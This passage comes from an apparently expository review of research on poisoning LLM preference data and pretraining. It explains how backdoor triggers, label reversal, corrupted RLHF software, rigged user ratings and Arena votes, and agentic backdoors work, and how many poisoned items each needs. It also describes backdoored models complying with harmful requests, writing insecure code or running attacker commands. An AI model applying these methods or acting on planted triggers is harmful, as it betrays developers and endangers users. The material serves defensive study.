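The comparison holds only after long training. After five passes over the data, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%, but after two passes it did hardly more damage than poisoning a random 0.5%. The effect also varied between models. After five passes with selected pairs, the trigger lowered the score that a clean reward model gave Llama 2's answers by 2.5 points when 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned and by 3.0 points when 1% were. For Mistral, the drops were 1.6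 and 4.6 points.

To choose the pairs, the attacker must first train the target model on the clean dataset. A substitute model may not work, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other.

Without a trigger, an attacker who chose which pairs to poison still had to reverse 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because poisoned labels without a distinctive signal have to counteract all the genuine ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues call such an attack impractical.

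### Corrupted training platforms

In some more recent work, the attacker tampers with the training software instead of contributing to the dataset. Many developers run RLHF with open-source software that they didn't write and may not have inspected. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers software that finds preference pairs on the attacker's chosen topic and reverses their labels before training. If the developer's data don't concern that topic, the software behaves normally.

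To test this, they imagined a developer who wants to reduce hate speech. They took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, about a quarter of which contained hate speech, and reversed some or all of the labels in that quarter. Reversing all of them lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. They then trained three versions of GPT-2 with PPO. Even when the software reversed only a quarter of the targeted labels, or about 6% of the dataset, there was a noticeable shift in the scores a clean reward model gave to the policies' answers.

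This is weak evidence about current systems. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the clean reward models that served as judges were right only about two thirds of the time. In one case, the attack seems to have lowered the quality of the answers rather than made them more hateful.

The threat is still worth taking seriously. Because the changes happen inside the training software, a developer could check every record in their own copy of the dataset and find nothing wrong. Besides changing labels, an attacker with this much control could replace the responses or alter the finished model directly, so checking the software matters more here than checking the data.

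### Triggers that are kinds of text

A fixed trigger works only if someone types it, and an unusual one is easier for a developer to spot because the same odd string recurs in the data. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed trigger with angry messages that ask for help with violence. The anger can be worded in any way, and a person can set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

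The researchers generated several thousand angry messages about subjects such as work, sport and family, and added a varied selection to violent prompts in HH-RLHF. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses to these prompts, then trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. To test the attack, they combined violent requests with angry messages absent from training and measured the share of requests that received an answer GPT-4.1 judged harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, this attack success rate was 71.7% at a poison ratio of 1% and 85.6% at 10%.

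Those rates overstate what the backdoor added. A comparison model with a fixed trigger unrelated to anger gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the same angry requests at 1% poisoning and 51.2% at 10%. Training on the angry messages therefore added about 24 and 34 percentage points, respectively. The poisoned models also gave harmful answers to 24–28% of normal prompts, so they weren't very safe even without the trigger.

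The backdoor succeeded about as often when the angry messages were on topics that weren't in the training messages. It also worked in conversation. When a model refused a violent request and the user responded angrily, the model complied within three attempts 75% of the time.

Dutta and colleagues' attack worked with 1% poisoned data, while Rando and Tramèr needed 5% with PPO. One likely reason is that Dutta and colleagues poisoned only pairs with violent requests and tested only on such requests. Rando and Tramèr also needed less poisoned data when they limited their attack to one topic.

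### When reversing labels cannot work

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) asked how many labels an attacker must reverse to steer DPO to a particular policy. They analysed a simplified policy in which the probability of response *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(*x*, *y*)), where ψ is a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the weights θ.

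For one pair, let Δψ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let *z* be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The pair contributes −βσ(−*z*)Δψ to the gradient, the vector that determines how training changes the weights. Reversing the label changes this contribution to βσ(*z*)Δψ. Since σ(*z*) + σ(−*z*) = 1, the difference is

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\Delta\psi + \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

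Because *z* no longer appears, reversing a given label shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. An attacker can add up these shifts in advance and look for a set of reversals that makes training converge to the target policy.

This also sets a minimum on the number of reversals. Let *g*† be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, which measures how strongly the genuine data and the training penalty pull the policy away from the target. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so one reversal shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least

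$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals. If β is 0.1 and the pull has size 60, for example, no attack with fewer than 300 can reach the target exactly. Attacks are harder still when the differences between paired responses point in many directions, because the shifts then partly cancel instead of adding up.

The loss is a sum over pairs, so doubling a dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles both the pull and the minimum. Similarly, Yang and colleagues report that *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proves that attackers who add new pairs must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

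In the simplified model, these formulas also show why triggers are so effective. If a signal is absent from the genuine data, no genuine pair offsets what the model learns about it from the attacker's data. But an attacker who can only reverse labels can't exploit this, because every shift follows a difference already present in some recorded pair. They must either gain control of the prompts or, as in RankPoison, use a signal already in the data.

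The practical tests were small. In one, which used 50 pairs from SHP, the researchers constructed a target that could be reached by reversing seven preferences, and their faster method found the right seven in under a millisecond. Seven out of 50 is 14% of the data, so this doesn't show that reversing a small share is enough for an attack to succeed. In a full neural network, the effect of a reversal generally changes during training, which makes the attack harder to plan in advance.

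### Whether DPO is easier to poison

DPO's reputation for being easy to poison comes largely from a comparison that exaggerates its vulnerability relative to PPO. The figure of 0.5% poisoned data for DPO comes from deliberately selected pairs and up to five passes through the data, while the 5% figure for PPO comes from random pairs and one pass. With random pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO no more vulnerable than PPO.

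Dutta and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same kind of trigger and the same poison ratios with both DPO and PPO. On Google's Gemma 2B, DPO was slightly more vulnerable. At a poison ratio of 1%, the attack success rate was 61.7% with DPO and 57.3% with PPO. At 10%, the rates were 76.0% and 69.2%.

DPO is most vulnerable to an attacker who can choose which pairs to poison. It trains the policy directly on the recorded responses, so the attacker can work out which records matter most. In PPO, poisoned pairs affect the policy only through a reward model, which scores responses that haven't been generated when the attacker chooses the pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that this extra step protects PPO. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness, but this did not make their reward models consistently worse than poisoning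 random ones did. A better selection method might still work against PPO, but nobody in these studies found one.

A model that learns the attacker's preference won't necessarily act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% poisoned pairs, using a set-up adapted from PoisonBench, a benchmark for poisoning attacks. After training, a Pythia model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred response in 98.7% of pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But the attack succeeded on only 30% of held-out tests with Pythia and 7% with Qwen.

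The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO optimises the relative preference between two responses, not the probability of the poisoned one. Suppose training raises the probability of the attacker's response from one in a million to one in 100,000, and lowers that of the other response from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The attacker's response is now the more likely of the two, but the model will still almost always produce something else.

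### How realistic the access is

In all of these experiments, the researchers altered public datasets and trained their own models rather than attacking deployed products. The results show that poisoning can work, but not how often anyone has tried it. Outsiders would find a real case hard to confirm, because most frontier developers keep their preference data private and a backdoor is difficult to find without knowing its trigger.

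The number of labels needed is a serious obstacle for a hired annotator. HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, so if they had all contributed equally, poisoning 5% of the data would have taken about six of them working together. Rando and Tramèr say that 5% may be impractical. Poisoning 0.5%, which corrupted the reward model but not the policy, would have taken about half of one annotator's work.

The attacker had a realistic advantage because the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the responses in HH-RLHF. Harmful prompts were also expected, since the data were meant to teach the model to refuse them, so a developer could not have found the attack just by searching for harmful content. Assigning the two tasks to different people would have made the attack harder, though colluding annotators could still have carried it out.

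Someone who publishes or maintains a dataset has much better access and can add triggers, write responses and search all the pairs for influential ones. Other developers may then train on the altered dataset. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* is one of the more plausible attacks because it requires only that a developer accept the added pairs.

The growing use of AI judges changes which of these attacks are possible. OLMo 3's developers labelled some preference pairs by model size, so no annotator could have reversed those labels. An attacker would have had to tamper with the prompts, the models that wrote the responses or the software that assembled the pairs.

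## Poisoning through ordinary user feedback

In the experiments so far, the attacker edited a dataset, worked as an annotator or controlled the training software. An ordinary chatbot user can do none of these things but can write prompts and rate the answers. Some companies train on those ratings.

### Why user ratings seemed safe

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed how six leading US developers use their customers' chats for training. All six feed user inputs back into their models, and only some let users opt out, according to Stanford HAI's article on the study, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Ratings give users more influence than chats alone, because ratings mark which answers to reinforce. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

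*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why poisoning through user feedback seemed low-risk. Companies pool feedback from many people, which should dilute any one person's dishonest ratings. Researchers had mostly found that preference training changes tone, style and refusals, not factual knowledge. And users rate text the model wrote, so they can't insert a false statement into the training data themselves.

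### Planting a false statement with ratings

Hillel and colleagues' attack gets around the third obstacle by having the model write the false statement. The attacker's prompt leads the model to give either a true statement or a false one, about equally often. The attacker then rates the false one up and the true one down.

The even chances help because training barely shifts a behaviour that is very rare or nearly universal, as the factor *p*(1 − *p*) showed earlier. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false statement in about 47% of attempts, so collecting 200 false statements would take about 430 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it in 43% of attempts, which suggests that more capable models also comply with such prompts. The researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, however.

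They did train Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, using KTO, the loss designed for single ratings. The training set had 2,000 items, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback and stood in for ordinary users' ratings. In one experiment the false statements described an animal that doesn't exist. The researchers then asked about the animal without the attacker's prompt, offered a true and a false answer, and recorded which one the model preferred:

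| What the attacker could do | False answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | 5% |
| Write prompts and rate the answers | 51% |
| The same, with the target question included in the prompts | 65% |
| Write the responses as well | 97% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

In a second experiment, the false statements were invented financial headlines. The model preferred these 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% after it, again with 200 poisoned items in 2,000. When the researchers diluted the poisoned ratings, mixing 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%.

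Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings had little effect because they concerned other subjects. An obscure subject thus gives an attacker the same advantage as a rare trigger. Averaging over many users protects the answers that many users rate, but few people ask a chatbot about a nonexistent animal. Still, 100 ratings in 10,100 is about 1% of the data. In a product with a million ratings, the same 100 would be 0.01%, far below any share the researchers tested.

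### What the model went on to say unprompted

These success rates measure only how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one when the test offered both. A real user would usually ask an open question, and the attack worked much less well on those. With training sets of up to 5,000 items, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model mostly reverted to its earlier answers about the animal and the headlines. It took 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000 for false statements to appear in 16% of its answers.

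By contrast, when the attacker could write the responses, 200 poisoned items put the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. Planting falsehoods is therefore much harder for an attacker who can't write the model's responses, though such an attacker could still make the model prefer the false option in a two-way choice.

The obstacle was much weaker for computer code. In a third experiment, the attacker rewarded code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. After training on 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned, the model used the insecure pattern in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that the model could already write the code both ways and only had to switch between them, while the invented animal contradicted what it had learned. This fits the finding in *Best-of-Venom* that selection amplifies only what a model already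 produces. The code result is also more worrying in practice, because insecure code usually runs normally and the person who asked for it may never notice.

The attack also seems to depend on the training method. With DPO on the same kind of data, the reported effect was 11% on the two-way questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Both figures are far below the 51–65% reported with KTO, which suggests that DPO was much less vulnerable in this one test, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

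The percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot for other reasons too. Zephyr is small and old, and UltraFeedback's AI ratings may differ a lot from what real users click. Ordinary users might also correct a false headline about the stock market, since many would ask about it. The researchers note that commercial systems may have safeguards they can't evaluate. But one person could easily supply a few hundred ratings, so a company that doesn't limit how many it accepts from each account is relying on other ratings to dilute the malicious ones, which did little in these tests.

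### Rigging votes on public comparison sites

Users also supply preferences on public comparison sites. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which normally hides the two models' names until the user has voted. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

To rig a vote, the attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this was easy. Simple classifiers that counted the words in a response could usually pick out a given model with more than 95% accuracy, once the researchers had chosen suitable prompts. The team then simulated an attacker who always voted for or against one model, using a copy of the site's records:

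| Change in the model's rank | Rigged votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker needs few votes, but any given model appears in only about one comparison in 65. The attacker therefore has to enter tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts, which the site can monitor and limit.

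Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can waste fewer prompts by also rigging votes between models other than the target. Because the site estimates all the scores together, such a vote can still help the target, for example by lowering the score of a model just above it. In simulations with about 1.7 million historical votes, where the attacker knew which models were answering, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about 10 places when the attacker used every comparison, and by about 4 when the attacker used only those that included the target. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which were answering, the gain averaged 3 to 5 places.

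Rank is a sensitive measure, however, because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order at the top, with no attacker involved. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that rigging 10% of votes moved each of three models by more than four places. None of these results shows how much a reward model would change if a developer trained it on the rigged votes.

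### What the site does about it

The researchers behind the voting simulation told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its staff on defences. They estimated the attacker's cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of prompts or votes, *m* the number that the site allows per account, and the three *c* terms are the costs of an account, of one action and of building the classifier. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about $440 for the classifier. Requiring users to log in makes accounts more expensive, and limits on use make the attacker buy more of them. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier each time, at about $2.20 per action. Taking the fifth-placed model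 to first would then cost roughly $450,000.

The site already had bot protection, limits on use and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. Its operators said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further measures. Since July 2025, the site has limited how many votes it keeps on each of the most repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. It also removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. LMArena described these users as voting arbitrarily, but the same filter could catch some attackers. According to the changelog, the site began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026,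 and the rankings changed only slightly.

Filters like these make an attack harder but don't prevent it. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past win rates, their best attack still gained about 6 places instead of 10. A test for unusual voters detected some strategies, but an attacker who mixed in ordinary-looking votes cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain.

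### Whether the votes become training data

The votes can reach developers in several ways. Arena's *Privacy Policy* says the site may share prompts, votes and ratings with the companies whose models it hosts, for use in "evaluating, improving, and developing their products", and that Arena doesn't necessarily control what those companies do with them. Arena also gives developers conversation data when they test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve the models, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy on rankings. Arena publishes some prompts with the voting results, according to its *FAQ*, so anyone can train on those, as Movva and colleagues did.

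Developers have a good reason to use Arena data. The AI company Cohere, in its summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, says 62.8% of the data is available to developers of proprietary models. The study reports that a model trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data beat its baseline by 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from difficult Arena prompts. This gain doesn't show that companies use the votes as preference labels, since the prompts are useful too. Arena disputes the study's separate claims about testing before release.

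If a developer does train on the votes, the site's defences may not protect the training. Arena describes its filters as part of how it calculates the rankings. It states in its ranking policy that it removes personal and sensitive information before sharing data, but not whether it also removes suspicious votes. The models' anonymity doesn't protect every vote either, because in one mode users choose which two models to compare and can see their names. Arena excludes these votes from the rankings but still collects them for research.

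The same gap exists for ordinary bias. In May 2026, Arena found that users in one kind of comparison tended to favour the answer on the left. It corrected for this when calculating scores but left the votes unchanged, so a developer training on the raw votes would have to correct for it separately.

These simulated attackers voted for one model whatever the subject. In a large dataset, their votes would at most train a reward model to score that model's style slightly higher, so someone who wanted to corrupt a model through Arena would probably vote differently. An attacker closer to the one in *LLM Hypnosis* would choose a subject that few others ask about, write prompts on it and vote for the false answers. Those votes might not affect the rankings at all, and a filter built to protect the rankings would be unlikely to catch them. None of these studies tested this attack.

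## How much poison is needed and whether later training removes it

Some of the attacks described so far needed a few hundred poisoned items, and others needed several per cent of the data. Several per cent of 10,000 pairs can be just a few hundred, but in a dataset of a million it is tens of thousands. A large dataset therefore offers protection only if attackers need a fixed share of it. A backdoor may also have to survive further training, because developers rarely stop after one stage.

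### Two attacks on 22 models

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, made the broadest comparison for preference data. They ran the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, training each with DPO. All the attacks are backdoors triggered by a short phrase in the prompt.

Fu and colleagues tested two attacks. In content injection, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF, or about 4,800 pairs, to train the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. In alignment deterioration, they reversed the labels on 5% of UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs, to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or attentive to instructions. They selected the UltraFeedback pairs rather than drawing them at random.

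Attack success for content injection is the share of triggered answers that mention the target, minus the share for a clean model. Attack success for alignment deterioration is the drop in a public reward model's score for the damaged quality. The overall score is average success multiplied by a stealth score, which falls if the model also behaves differently without the trigger. Average stealth was above 97% for all but one model, so the overall score is usually close to the success rate.

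Overall scores for content injection ranged from 0.67 for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.34 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Scores for alignment deterioration ranged only from 13.02 to 33.12. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty by at most 12.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a model resists poisoning, because the rate can vary widely with the target and the trigger. The attack on Mistral succeeded 86% of the time with Starbucks as the target and 4% with Tesla. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for Tesla on Llama 3 8B, the success rate ranged from 5% to 97%, and the trigger from their main comparison was near the bottom of that range. Yi-1.5-9B may actually resist poisoning, since it mentioned Tesla or Trump in under 10% of answers even after five passes through the data.

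Larger models were not consistently safer. Average success at content injection rose from 37% to 82% between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5, but fell from 67% to 12% between the 7- and 13-billion versions of Llama 2. With alignment deterioration, the larger model lost more points in every family that Fu and colleagues tested at several sizes, partly because larger clean models scored higher and had more points to lose.

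The models could also respond to triggers they had not seen in training. In one experiment, the trigger was a statement of the current year. Two years marked the poisoned pairs, and the two years before them marked clean pairs. Llama 3 8B then scored about 27 for helpfulness with the poisoned years and 28 to 32 with later years that were absent from the data. With earlier years it scored about 63, like a clean model. A developer who blocks one trigger may therefore leave related ones working.

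### How the effect grows with the poison ratio

Fu and colleagues varied the ratio for content injection from 0.01% to 5% and describe the result as log-linear. What they fitted is the logarithm of how often the target appears, as a linear function of the ratio itself. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fit is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where *f* is the share of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the poison ratio. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies *f* by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a ratio of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

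At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, the six equations that Fu and colleagues fitted imply that mentions become only 6% to 20% more frequent, starting from a very low base. For this attack, that seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. The fits also become unreliable at higher ratios. At 3%, the one for Llama 3 8B and Trump predicts that more than 100% of answers will mention him.

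### Shares and counts

The dataset in that experiment had a fixed size, so raising the share of poisoned pairs also raised their number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effects of share and number by pretraining models on different amounts of text. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and in the main comparison each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

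An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model, but 250 were enough for all of them, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. An equation they fitted to the results implies that a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers to German. Its success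 rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

As with rare triggers in preference data, the clean examples probably don't offset what the poisoned ones teach. Also, all the clean data added in the Llama experiment were harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned ones, so the attacker supplied half of the answers to harmful requests however large the dataset became. Adding more refusals might have diluted the attack more.

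Without a trigger, the share matters again, as in the analysis of reversed labels by Yang and colleagues.

### Whether the count carries over to preference data

Some evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples, and not just their share of the data, matters for preference data too. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, poisoned ratings worked nearly as well after heavy dilution with ordinary ones. But none of these studies measured how the policy behaves when clean preference pairs are added to a fixed number of poisoned ones.

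The number itself probably does not carry over to preference training, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to write the poisoned text, whereas preference training teaches it that one response is better than another. When Fu and colleagues moved a content-injection attack from preference training to supervised fine-tuning, its average success rose from 4% to 86% for Phi-2, from 43% to 95% for Llama 3 8B and from 82% to 97% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Yang and colleagues describe the effect of preference data on the policy as "less direct and harder to predict" than the effect of numerical rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.

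When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. Developers often use lower learning rates for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning, which would tend to raise the number needed.

Gibberish is also a limited test, because it is easy to learn and measure and harms nobody directly. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety training. The Llama experiment partly addresses this because it planted compliance with harmful requests, but it used supervised examples rather than preference pairs. A developer can reasonably conclude that a larger dataset is poor protection against a trigger, but not that 250 poisoned preference pairs would be enough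 for an attack.

### Which backdoors survive clean training

A backdoor's survival seems to depend heavily on whether later training opposes the planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning (2%), and the attack then succeeded on more than 90% of triggered requests. After DPO or PPO on clean harmlessness data from HH-RLHF, the success rate was close to zero in all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

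That preference data rewards safe answers to harmful requests, so it works directly against the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found a similar pattern. The study's researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Backdoors for producing gibberish, manipulating the model's beliefs and stealing prompts survived, while one for unlocking harmful answers persisted less strongly. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

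Souly and colleagues tried to remove their language-switching backdoor by training the models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia 6.9B, which had acquired the backdoor in pretraining, similar training cut it to nearly zero.

In contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted behaviour that the later training did not address. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so that a certain kind of text in the input would lead an agent to run an attacker's command. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences from HH-RLHF, and reinforcement learning, without a preference-trained reward model, on command-line tasks that a program could check.

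Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. By this measure, the attack success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate rose with model size, from 13% for the 0.6-billion model to 52% for the 1.7-billion model and 93% for the 4-billion model. It also depended on the style of the planted documents, and with another style the 4-billion model's rate was only 3%.

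This behaviour took far more poison than gibberish did. A ratio of 0.1% is about half a million documents here. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents and a different, rarer trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues produced a much stronger backdoor with a tenth as many documents.

Other work on agents has found that backdoors can partly survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean supervised training on solved software tasks cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After clean reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so these small increases could be due to chance, but in another setting the rate rose from 51% to 70%.

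Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor when the planted behaviour earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to consult an outside source that the attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. Because the source gave correct answers, consulting it raised the reward, and the rate rose to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on new ones. The attacker had altered neither the reinforcement-learning data nor the reward. The covariance condition predicts this increase, provided the behaviour already occurs at least occasionally. When Lai and colleagues started from a model trained with only 2% poisoned examples, the behaviour did not become more frequent.

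None of these studies varied only whether the later training opposed the behaviour, so the explanation is tentative. An earlier study by Hubinger and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, is a counterexample, because backdoors fine-tuned into Claude models persisted through safety training, especially in larger models.

Removal is much easier for a developer who knows the trigger, because ordinary clean training includes no prompts that contain it. Fu and colleagues retrained a poisoned Llama 3 8B on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with clean answers. Mentions of Trump across 8,552 answers fell from 7,397 to 18, compared with 36 for a model that had never been poisoned.

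### Poison in two stages

Although clean preference training removed the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues had planted, a small amount of poison in the preference data could keep it alive. These are their results for Qwen3 1.7B with DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned in supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
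| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs as the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of the pairs, but the two datasets differ in size. The split attack takes about 23 refusal examples and 425 pairs, while poisoning 1.5% of the pairs takes about 640. Splitting the attack therefore needed roughly 30% fewer poisoned items, though the attacker would need access to both datasets.

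When the training used a separate reward model, the attack needed poison in both the reward model's data and the supervised fine-tuning data. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data alone had almost no effect, as did poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data alone. Poisoning that 5% along with 2% of the refusal examples produced a working backdoor in the larger models. The attack failed on Qwen3 1.7B even when 10% of the preference data was poisoned.

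The combination probably works because the supervised stage makes harmful answers common when the trigger is present, so the poisoned reward model has harmful answers to reward. Rando and Tramèr created a backdoor by poisoning about 5% of preference pairs, so the same ratio may have failed here because the models, the training settings or the measure of success differed.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the earlier backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments don't establish this, because they added the poisoned preference data while the backdoor was still active. A better test put clean DPO between supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data then did not revive the backdoor. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO with the poisoned reward model. Poison in preference data may therefore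 last longer than earlier poison, partly because less clean training follows it.

### The gap between ranking and writing

In the DPO experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, described earlier, Wu and colleagues tried to make models speak negatively of AI whenever a prompt concerned it. The models came to rank the attacker's response first in about 99% of poisoned pairs, but they spoke negatively of AI much less often than that. Before DPO, Pythia and Qwen had each done so on 1% of test prompts.

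The rankings come from the poisoned training pairs, while the answers come from new prompts. Some of the gap could therefore be a failure to generalise to new prompts, and some could be the difference between preferring a response and writing one. Ranking new pairs, or generating answers to the training prompts, would help separate these explanations.

Ranking accuracy did not show which model the poisoning affected more. Qwen learned the rankings slightly better than Pythia, but its outputs followed them far less often. Qwen's score on a helpfulness test also rose from 58.2% to 76.5% during the poisoned training. This would have helped the attacker, because a developer looking at that score would have thought the dataset was good.

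### Why the success rates are not comparable

The main results come from different stages of training, and each study defined success in its own way:

| Source | Poison | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3% of DPO pairs | 22 models, 0.5–32 billion parameters | Rise in the share of answers that mention the target | 1–82 points |
| Fu and colleagues | 5% of DPO pairs | The same 22 | Fall in a reward model's score | 13–33 points |
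| Souly and colleagues | 250 pretraining documents | 0.6–13 billion parameters | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | Success in all sizes |
| Souly and colleagues | 50–90 fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share of answers that switch to German | Over 80% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 0.5% of refusal examples and 1% of DPO pairs | Qwen3 1.7B | Share of harmful requests the model complies with | 100% |
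| Sanderson and colleagues | 2% of refusal examples and 5% of reward-model pairs | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Share of harmful requests the model complies with | High together, near zero separately |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | Qwen3 4B | At least one of 32 attempts produces the command | 92.7% after all stages |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | 2,500 of 5,000 agent examples | 3 and 7 billion parameters | Share of 100 triggered tests | 55% and 44% after clean training |
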